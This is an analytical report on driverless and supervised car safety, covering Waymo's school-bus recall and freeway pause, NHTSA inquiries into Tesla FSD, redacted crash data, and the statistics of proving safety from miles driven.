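American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. A local television station aired video of it. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October because of this one incident. The agency reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had very probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

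*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a company files with NHTSA when it recalls a vehicle, gives Waymo's own chronology. It begins on the same day, with a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo traced the fault to its software update of 20 August, which its release process failed to stop before wide deployment in mid-September. Waymo's cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus it was waiting for. The car then drove on to get out of the way.

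Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October a company safety committee decided not to wait for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed the correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The repair took eight weeks from the first known incident. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. By then it had linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

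But the violations continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists new ones on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the Austin school district's count to 24 since the start of the school year. The district had also complained of five incidents in November after Waymo's updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of those five may have involved cars without the correction, which Waymo was still installing until 17 November, but the December and January violations happened after installation ended.

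A remote worker made the decisive mistake on 12 January. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo stopped for a bus and sent the worker, who was in Michigan, a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus. Waymo's November update corrected a different error, so it could have worked as intended without preventing this one.

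The recall may also have covered only part of the problem. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, and Austin's count starts in the first week of classes in August. Waymo blamed a faulty update that it did not deploy widely until mid-September. If the earliest violations do date from May and August, the cars had some trouble with school buses before that update.

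On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. The rate of incidents may still have fallen after the update. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and NHTSA had much longer to collect incidents afterwards, from a growing fleet.

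Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That period includes the summer holidays, and citations usually depend on cameras on the bus, which every school bus in Austin has but buses elsewhere may not. If the claim is correct and the violations did stop, they stopped around four months after the update meant to end them.

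The company also argued that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations, and Waymo's 24 were a tiny share. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, replied that about 98 per cent of those cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. His comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because it is the registered owner of a whole fleet, which passes far more buses than one motorist does. Violations per bus encountered would be a fairer measure, and NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each car had met a stopped school bus. But Waymo can correct all of its cars at once, so it should be better than separate drivers at avoiding repeat mistakes.

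Tesla's school-bus problem became public much earlier. The Dawn Project, which campaigns on technology safety, aired Super Bowl advertisements in 2023 and 2024 that showed Teslas running FSD failing to stop for school buses. The group chose which videos to show, but two former Tesla labelers told Reuters that they had seen similar clips inside the company. Reuters reported in May 2026 that FSD had still struggled with school buses in recent months, more than three years after the first advertisement. Tesla knew about the problem and had teams working on it, but Reuters gives no date for a fix. The 2023 and 2026 errors may also have different causes, because Tesla released version 12 of FSD in between.

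### Closed lanes and work zones

In early April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a sign that closed a freeway ramp, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). Waymo placed some restrictions on freeway driving, but in May its cars entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reproduces a 19 May post in which a passenger wrote that his car had gone through cones, swerved around trucks and driven away from the police. The video he posted is mostly audio and doesn't confirm each of those details.

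Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. The cars kept carrying passengers on surface streets while engineers changed and tested the software, partly in simulation. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, about ten weeks after the passenger's video. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports that riders had to join a list and wait for approval, and that Waymo might still route cars around problems it already knew about. The Bay Area and Los Angeles were to follow within days.

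No Waymo passengers were exposed to the freeway fault while the company worked on it. But Waymo also stopped collecting driverless miles where its software had failed, so it had to judge the fix mainly from tests and simulation. Bringing passengers back gradually was a sensible response to that uncertainty. So far, the main public evidence that the fix worked is Waymo's decision to resume service.

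Crash reports would have been a poor way to find this fault. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* notes that when Waymo recalled the software, federal data listed only four incidents involving its vehicles on or near Phoenix-area freeways, and none involved a construction zone.

The evidence on Tesla and work zones is thin. Two of the former employees Reuters interviewed said clips showed FSD entering work zones, and one described a car that nearly struck workers. Neither account includes a date for the incident or for any correction.

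A crash on 13 October 2026 involved a similar hazard, although it happened at an accident scene. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla driving through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, that police had marked with cones and flares. The car hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators have not confirmed that the software was active.

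### Fog, dust and sun glare

FSD is supposed to warn the driver when the car's cameras can't see well enough. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into FSD after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the software detected that the cameras' view had deteriorated and warned the driver in time.

Tesla changed the warning system, but this evidently did not solve the problem. By March 2026 NHTSA was looking at nine crashes. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that Tesla told the agency an update would have affected about a third of them. NHTSA found failures both before and after software updates. In several crashes FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the warning came just before impact.

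That month NHTSA raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. On 2 July it sent Tesla 24 further information requests, due by 12 August. 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying Electrek's reporting, says one seeks material connected with an internal Tesla document about the value of the radar it had given up. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. The change made the warning easier to miss in the same year that NHTSA began asking whether drivers were getting enough warning, though Tesla may have had a good reason, such as too many false alarms.

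In October 2026, two years after NHTSA opened the inquiry, Digital Trends still described it as an engineering analysis. The only dated public evidence about the remedy is from March 2026, and it counted against the remedy.

### Red lights and wrong-way driving

NHTSA announced a second inquiry into FSD on 9 October 2025, eight days before it opened its inquiry into Waymo and school buses. The FSD inquiry covered about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. Other reports described cars moving into oncoming lanes. Some owners accused Tesla of failing to fix the problem or even admit that it existed, according to a Xinhua story in 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

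Tesla released a software update that same week. By December NHTSA was investigating 62 complaints, but the four added since the update are weak evidence of whether it worked, since people can report old incidents as well as new ones. Tesla was due to answer the agency's questions on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA gave it five more weeks (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). In May, Reuters counted the inquiry among four active investigations into FSD and Autopilot. In September, CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* mentioned both this inquiry and the visibility inquiry, and gave no sign that NHTSA had closed this one.

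Waymo reached a diagnosis and a recall much sooner than Tesla, but its fault was easier to diagnose. Its engineers could trace the bus incidents to one mistaken inference in one release. Tesla's faults, running red lights and turning into the wrong lane, may have several causes, and a network that learned to drive by imitation may not contain a single rule that engineers could correct to fix them. Tesla might therefore have made progress on red-light running without being able to give a date for the fix.

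### The four dates compared

| Fault | First public sign | Acknowledgement | Software change | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | September 2025, Atlanta video | NHTSA, 17 October 2025; Waymo's recall, 5 December | 5–17 November 2025 | disputed: no citations since March 2026, says Waymo; NHTSA still asking |
| Tesla, school buses | early 2023, Super Bowl advertisement | internal teams, known from interviews published in 2026 | no public date | none; trouble reported into 2026 |
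| Waymo, freeway work zones | spring 2026 | freeway pause, May 2026 | between May and July 2026 | service resumed from 29 July 2026 |
| Tesla, work zones | labelers' accounts, May 2026 | no public date | no public date | none |
| Tesla, poor visibility | by October 2024 | NHTSA, October 2024 | updates without public dates | NHTSA found failures after updates |
| Tesla, red lights and wrong lanes | by October 2025 | NHTSA, October 2025 | an update in October 2025, effect unknown | none |

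The blanks in Tesla's rows mean that a customer has no way to check whether the car still makes a mistake that somebody filmed three years ago. Tesla releases new versions often, and some of them may have reduced such errors.

### Withdrawing cars and updating them

Waymo could take its cars off freeways almost overnight because it owns them and chooses their routes. Tesla could also use a software update to disable FSD in certain conditions, but it would be taking away a feature that customers had paid for. Tesla usually argues, to regulators and in court, that it has repeatedly told drivers to stay ready to intervene. The supervising driver is therefore the main safeguard while engineers work on a fault.

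Relying on the driver to catch faults works reasonably well when the driver can see the problem coming. An attentive driver approaching a stopped school bus will notice if the Tesla isn't slowing down. It works less well when the software acts suddenly, and many drivers in the traffic-violation inquiry said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. It fails if the driver has stopped watching. In September 2026 a member of Congress cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas.

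Being able to withdraw cars protects people only if the operator is willing to do it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during the hours when children were getting on and off buses. *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News) reported that Waymo refused. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient when it announced the recall. The violations later that month showed that it had been too confident. Money may also have influenced the refusal. A car kept off freeways can still complete most trips by a slower route, but a car kept off all roads during school bus hours earns nothing in that time.

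Tesla's great advantage is the number of cars it can update. In 2023 it recalled about 2 million vehicles, roughly 650 times as many as Waymo recalled over school buses, and used a software update to make Autopilot better at keeping drivers attentive. Few carmakers could have corrected so many cars without asking owners to visit a workshop.

But in both cases, deciding on a fix and establishing whether it worked took longer than installing it. Waymo took more than five weeks from the first known bus incident to decide to issue a correction, and then 12 days to install it. A year later, NHTSA was still asking whether it had worked. Tesla had a similar problem at a larger scale. Its 2023 recall followed a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles, and in May 2026 NHTSA was still investigating whether the recall's software update had been sufficient. Fast updates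 can also spread a new fault as easily as a correction. Waymo's August 2025 release spread one, though in a fleet far smaller than Tesla's.

### What redaction hides

Outsiders can date a repair only if they know which software each car was running when it failed, and Tesla withholds this. The federal Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver-assistance or driverless systems. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes reports in which Tesla blacked out the account of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, all as confidential business information. A reader cannot tell from such a report whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD, or whether the crash came before or after a particular update. Hill and Parkinson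 (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raised the same problem in November.

A version number would probably be of little use to a competitor, and Tesla already shows it to the car's owner. Companies have a stronger reason to withhold a detailed crash narrative, which might reveal legitimate secrets about how a system works.

The visibility inquiry is also difficult to follow. Land Line found 55 documents in NHTSA's public file, nearly all fully redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction. Tesla has acknowledged that it may have underreported crashes because of limits in its data, so even NHTSA may not know when the failures became more or less common.

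Waymo benefits from confidentiality as well. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA marked the manufacturer's incident count and the total as confidential in the filing that opened the recall query. The public knows that most of the incidents came after the fix, but not whether that means six out of ten or sixty out of a hundred. Waymo's earlier recall report does give the dates of the faulty release, the first known incident, the decision to correct the fault and the last installation, because a company reporting this kind of defect has to provide a chronology. NHTSA's two inquiries into FSD had produced no comparable public account from Tesla by the autumn of 2026.

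## What supervised and driverless miles can each prove

Crashes depend partly on luck, so a dangerous car can drive many miles without one. Still, the number of miles and crashes limits how dangerous the car could be. This limit applies to the software if the car is driverless, but to the software and the driver together if the car is supervised. Driving more supervised miles does not show how much each contributes to safety.

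### What miles without a death can prove

Suppose a fleet drives n miles and nobody dies. If the true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and the chance of driving all n miles without one is (1 − r)^n. For very small r, this is almost exactly e^(−rn). Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would give a record this good less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n miles with no deaths, the rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

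In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the policy research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's self-driving project had 55 test cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

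Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 are 3.7 million short of RAND's 275 million, a gap its cars should have closed within a week or two, since they drive millions of miles a week. But the 3/n rule applies only if there have been no deaths, and even a fairly safe fleet could have one. A fleet with half the human death rate would average about 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles and have a 22 per cent chance of none. With a death rate 80 per cent below the human one, the chance would still be only 55 per cent.

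After a death, the fleet has to drive further to support the same claim. The blog post *how safe is tesla autopilot* (2016) calculates how much further, using a target of 94 million miles between fatal crashes. Demonstrating that rate takes 282 million miles with no fatal crash, 446 million with one and 592 million with two. The multiplier in the rule of three therefore rises from 3 to 4.7 after one fatal crash and 6.3 after two.

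Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The comparison with RAND's figure is also inexact, because RAND used the national death rate for all roads and vehicles, including trucks and motorcycles. On its data page, Waymo compares crash rates on city streets and advises against using national benchmarks. A local benchmark could make the required distance longer or shorter.

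### Why injuries settle sooner than deaths

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that a fleet is no worse than the average human. Measuring its death rate, or showing that it is safer, requires observing enough deaths. Estimating a rate to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, events. At human rates, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, but only 125 million to record 96 injuries.

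Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed for deaths, injuries and crashes:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| its own rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
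| rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row shows the miles needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Waymo has driven more miles than the table requires for injuries and crashes, but only a fraction of the billions needed for deaths.

A larger improvement takes fewer miles to prove. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND, the driver-assistance company Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo for using the normal distribution in their estimates, because it is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The inaccuracy matters little over RAND's 11 billion miles, in which about 99 deaths would be expected, but it matters a lot for a much safer fleet. Suppose that driverless cars reduced deaths by 80 per cent, about as much as Waymo says its cars reduce injuries. By an exact calculation for small counts,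 578 million miles, a little over twice Waymo's total in June 2026, would have an 87 per cent chance of showing that the cars are safer than human drivers.

Until then, injuries are a useful but imperfect guide to deaths, because a car could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people. Minor crashes are common enough to give clear results soonest, but they have the least reliable human benchmark because people often don't report them. Waymo cites federal estimates that 60 per cent of property-damage crashes and 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police.

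Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software avoids the errors that kill people now, but it can't show how often the software would make a fatal error that no human driver would make.

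### What a supervised crash rate measures

Tesla's counter stood at 18.0 billion miles in late November 2026, well above the 11 billion needed, by RAND's standard, to detect a 20 per cent improvement in the death rate. But these miles measure how safe the car is with a driver ready to correct it.

If the software makes f dangerous errors per mile, each of which would cause a crash if uncorrected, and the driver misses a share m of them, the crash rate from these errors is f × m. The following figures are invented, but they show how poorly this crash rate can reflect how often the software errs.

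| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors (f) | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| Share the driver misses (m) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Crashes with a driver (f × m) | 1 in 5 million miles | 1 in 5 million miles |
| Crashes without a driver (f) | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| Errors the driver corrects in 5 million miles | 4,999 | 49 |

The two cars have the same crash rate with a driver, but Car A would crash a hundred times as often as Car B without one. A company could drive another billion supervised miles in each and measure the shared rate of 1 in 5 million very precisely, but the crash counts still wouldn't show which car had the better software.

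A car can have a very good supervised record even if its software is unfit to drive alone. At RAND's rate, human drivers have one reported crash about every 530,000 miles. With a driver supervising, software errors in either car would cause crashes only about a tenth as often as that, but without one, even Car B would crash more than five times as often as the average human.

In its European filing, Tesla attributes its collision figures to the whole supervised system, including the driver's ability to take over and the system that monitors the driver's attention. It argues that judging FSD only by how well it performs manoeuvres would misrepresent its safety. That is reasonable for a product sold for use with a supervising driver, but the collision figures therefore can't justify removing the driver.

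Tesla's road tests in Europe have the same limitation, and they are also short. Tesla attributes no collision in them to the software, but by the 3/n rule, even the larger of its two mileage totals, nearly 1 million, shows only that the rate of such collisions is below about 3 per million miles. At the rates Tesla reports, European customers driving by hand on the same classes of road would be expected to have about one collision in that distance. Tesla's trained operators also drove almost 2 million miles by hand in Europe without a collision, so careful drivers may explain much of the clean record.

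### How to separate the software from the driver

Car A's drivers have to correct about a hundred times as many dangerous errors as Car B's, but the record of interventions can obscure this difference because drivers also take over when they don't need to. Suppose they do so once every 100 miles in both cars. Over 5 million miles, that adds 50,000 needless interventions to each log, bringing the totals to 54,999 for Car A and 50,049 for Car B, a difference of about 10 per cent.

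Intervention logs are more useful when trained drivers follow a fixed rule for when to intervene. In Tesla's fixed-route tests in Europe, FSD failed a test if the driver had to intervene to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. The published counts add up to 2,267 failures in about 233,000 tests, or just under 1 per cent. FSD did worst at stop signs and bus lanes, where it failed about 7 per cent of the time.

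The cars met many tests on every mile, so a one per cent failure rate meant a failed test about every six miles. This estimate uses a total of about 14,200 miles, which the route lengths and numbers of runs imply. The usual rate of interventions should be lower, because Tesla chose these routes for their difficulty and a single intervention may have failed two tests, for example at an intersection with a traffic light. Tesla counted none of the failures as safety-critical, so the errors may have been mild, or the trained drivers may have stepped in early. The tests do not give a value for f, but they provide more information about the software than a million miles without a collision.

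Replaying the interventions in simulation can help sort them, but the simulator has to be more accurate as the software's dangerous errors become rarer. Suppose it wrongly predicts a crash in 1 per cent of the needless interventions, adding 500 false errors for each car. The estimate for Car A rises from 4,999 to 5,499, which is still close, but the estimate for Car B rises from 49 to 549, about eleven times too high.

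A driverless trial avoids this problem because nobody in the car can correct an error, so m is 1 and the crash rate equals f. Car A would probably crash within its first few thousand miles. It would take 300,000 miles without a crash to show that a car makes fewer than one such error per 100,000 miles. By RAND's figures, it would take about 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that the car crashes no more often than human drivers. Both distances are short compared with Tesla's billions of supervised miles.

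People may get hurt in a driverless trial if the software is bad, so a company needs good evidence from interventions and simulation first. It should also begin with few cars. Waymo's gates largely follow this order, and Tesla is now running a trial of this kind with its own robotaxis.

### What happens to attention when errors become rare

Cars A and B could be the same car a few years apart. If dangerous errors by Tesla's system became a hundred times rarer, and drivers became a hundred times more likely to miss each one, the crash rate from these errors would stay the same.

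Drivers will probably become less attentive as the software improves, though nobody knows by how much. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month has to correct a dangerous error about once a month in Car A, but would meet one only about every eight years in Car B. Car A's errors give its driver regular practice and reminders to watch the road, while someone driving Car B may face a potentially fatal error without ever having seen a dangerous one before.

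Tesla has evidence that drivers using FSD keep watching during lane changes. It used cabin cameras to track drivers' gaze during 28,307 lane changes by its European engineering cars, some made with FSD and some by hand. In the five seconds before the car crossed the line in a lane change to the right, 91.8 per cent of drivers using FSD looked at least once at a mirror, a side window or the screen, compared with 81.4 per cent of those driving by hand. For lane changes to the left, the figures were 92.4 and 90.7 per cent. Tesla calls this "strong evidence against overreliance or complacency".

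The study suggests that people can still check their surroundings while supervising a lane change. But drivers know when to look if the turn signal is on, whereas they get no warning of a sudden swerve. Tesla also counted a glance at the screen as a safety check, although the screen may not show a vehicle the software has missed. The main results come from Tesla's engineering cars. Tesla says it found similar results on demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers, but those drives can't show how someone behaves after a year of uneventful commuting.

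The videos of people asleep in moving Teslas show that m is sometimes 1, but not how common this is.

A better study would have people supervise a car through a long period of nearly faultless driving, then have the car make a planned error on a closed course, where a late reaction would do no harm. Comparing new users with people who have used FSD for a year would show whether m rises with experience. None of the eight studies on Tesla's European dashboard does this.

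Crash trends provide some indirect evidence. Tesla reports that minor collisions per mile with FSD fell by about 40 per cent off highways between 2024 and 2025. If this reflects fewer crashes from software errors, the software there improved by more than enough to offset any loss of driver attention. The highway rate did not change significantly. Perhaps neither the software nor drivers' attention changed much, or perhaps the software improved while drivers paid less attention.

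The model also treats all errors as equally easy to catch, although sudden ones give the driver much less time to react. If an update fixes mostly the slow, obvious errors, drivers will intervene much less often while the crash rate barely falls. They may then trust the car more, even though the remaining errors are the ones they are most likely to miss.

### What driverless miles leave out

A driverless record applies only to the roads and weather the cars have driven in. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets because it has limited freeway miles, and the cities in its comparison get little snow. Its record in Phoenix is therefore weak evidence of how its cars would handle a snowy freeway in Denver.

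Even within Waymo's service area, the evidence about deaths is thin for individual cities. Waymo drove 8.6 million miles in Atlanta through June 2026. If nobody had died during those miles, the 3/n rule would still allow a rate as high as 35 deaths per 100 million miles, about 30 times the national average.

The software changes as well, so the total combines miles driven by versions that may behave differently. Waymo pools them because dividing the data would make the results less certain, and it notes that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling makes sense for estimating how many crashes Waymo's service has prevented so far, but it is less useful for judging the latest version. Suppose older versions have driven 250 million miles, and a new one with twice their crash rate has driven 20 million. The new version would raise the overall rate by only about 7 per cent, which would be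 easy to mistake for chance.

Insurers face this problem too, because they must set prices before a new software version or city has much of a record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each software release as an abrupt change in risk and a move to a new city as a further change. For instance, a version trained mainly on Phoenix streets might do worse on San Francisco's denser grid.

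Jang analysed 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. Jang's model estimates a city's crash rate by combining its own record with evidence from elsewhere, and gives the local record more weight as it grows. The local record received a weight of 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of each city's estimate came from elsewhere. Jang also tried to use roads, traffic and past crashes to identify which cities are most alike. Waymo would need to operate in about twelve cities before anyone could tell whether comparing cities this way improves the predictions.

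Individual software versions aren't in use long enough for anyone to learn much about their death rates. Jang gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, which implies roughly 4 million a week in the first half of 2026. A version used for two months would cover about 33 million miles. Even if nobody died in that distance, its death rate could still be eight times the human average. Injuries are more informative because, at Waymo's reported rate, there would be about 22 injury crashes over the same distance. If a version doubled that rate, the increase would probably be noticeable before the company replaced it.

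Miles driven by older software versions are evidence that a new version is safe only if the update hasn't made the car more dangerous. Waymo has to judge this in advance, and it missed the school-bus fault of August 2025. That fault caused no known collisions, so it would not have appeared in the crash rates either.

Tesla can check a new version against crash data much sooner than Waymo can. At its recent pace, FSD covers a billion miles in just over three weeks. At the national rate, one would expect about 11 deaths over that distance. If most of the fleet installed a new version, Tesla could probably tell within a month or two whether deaths had risen sharply. It would then need the intervention logs and simulations to find out whether the software had become worse or drivers had stopped paying attention.

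## Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers in the same cities. This comparison is published by Waymo and covers the 271.3 million miles its cars drove through June 2026. Outside researchers have reached similar conclusions by other methods, but much of their data also comes from Waymo.

### How Waymo makes the comparison

Raw crash counts are a poor measure of safety because they rise with the size of the fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. Over the same period, its driverless mileage there rose from about 5 million a year to nearly 33 million, so reported crashes per mile fell by about half. This decline is hard to interpret, however, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports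 of many trivial contacts in June 2025.

Waymo gets its crash data from the reports it must file under the Standing General Order. It estimates that in 41 per cent of its collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Its main comparison therefore uses only crashes that injured someone, inside or outside the Waymo, or set off an airbag, regardless of who was at fault.

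The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. For injury crashes, it divides the police figure by 0.68 to account for the 32 per cent that never reach the police. It does not adjust the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

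Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but comparing it with a rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as bad.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate |
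|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | about 3 | about 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183 | about 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 | about 437 |

The last two columns are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8 per cent, so the expected number is 55/0.948, or about 58.

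Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide, even though Waymo's cars had only three serious-injury crashes. If they averaged nine over this distance, which would still be 84 per cent below the benchmark, they would have three or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time.

Missing records are a bigger concern. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if the police report classifies it that way, and it marks the case "unknown" if it has not obtained the report by the time it publishes. Its figures through December 2025 imply about 3 serious-injury crashes against 38 expected. The next 100 million miles therefore added about 20 to the expected number and none to Waymo's count. This may be accurate, but Waymo is also least likely to have obtained police reports for recent crashes.

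The result for all injuries does not depend much on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

### Which crashes became rarer

Waymo also breaks down its injury crashes by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
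| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Intersection crashes account for nearly half of the total reduction. A driver can prevent many of them by stopping at red lights and waiting for a safe gap, and software should do this more reliably than people, who are sometimes drunk or impatient.

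Front-to-rear crashes fell much less and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car stopped at a light can do little about a driver approaching from behind. But the table does not show how often the Waymo was in front, or whether it had braked unnecessarily.

### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has examined who hit whom in crashes. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas. It too left out freeways.

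The study used the companies' descriptions of crashes involving automated cars to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report. It included doubtful cases, which makes Waymo's record look worse. Of 736 crashes across all companies, it classed 159 as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

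Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives overall reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, where human drivers would have had 1.9.

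The researchers' judgement about what people would report is subjective, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions. But Waymo's rate would match the human one only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they rated too minor. Their ratings were also consistent with police involvement, which the reports mentioned in 68 per cent of the crashes rated reportable and 16 per cent of those rated too minor.

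In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos rear-ended another car twice and were rear-ended 13 times. Per mile, Waymos rear-ended others 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 per cent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although that difference was not statistically significant. If sudden braking were a serious problem, one would expect drivers to rear-end Waymos more often than other cars.

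Individual stops can still be unnecessary. On 27 August 2026 a driver in Denver hit a stopped car and pushed it into an empty Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that both human drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said the car was yielding to a pedestrian waiting to cross. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely, which settles legal fault but not whether the Waymo needed to stop so abruptly.

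The two analyses differ most over San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense districts. The IIHS area also includes Oakland and other places outside Waymo's territory at the time. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain why IIHS found only a small overall reduction in San Francisco.

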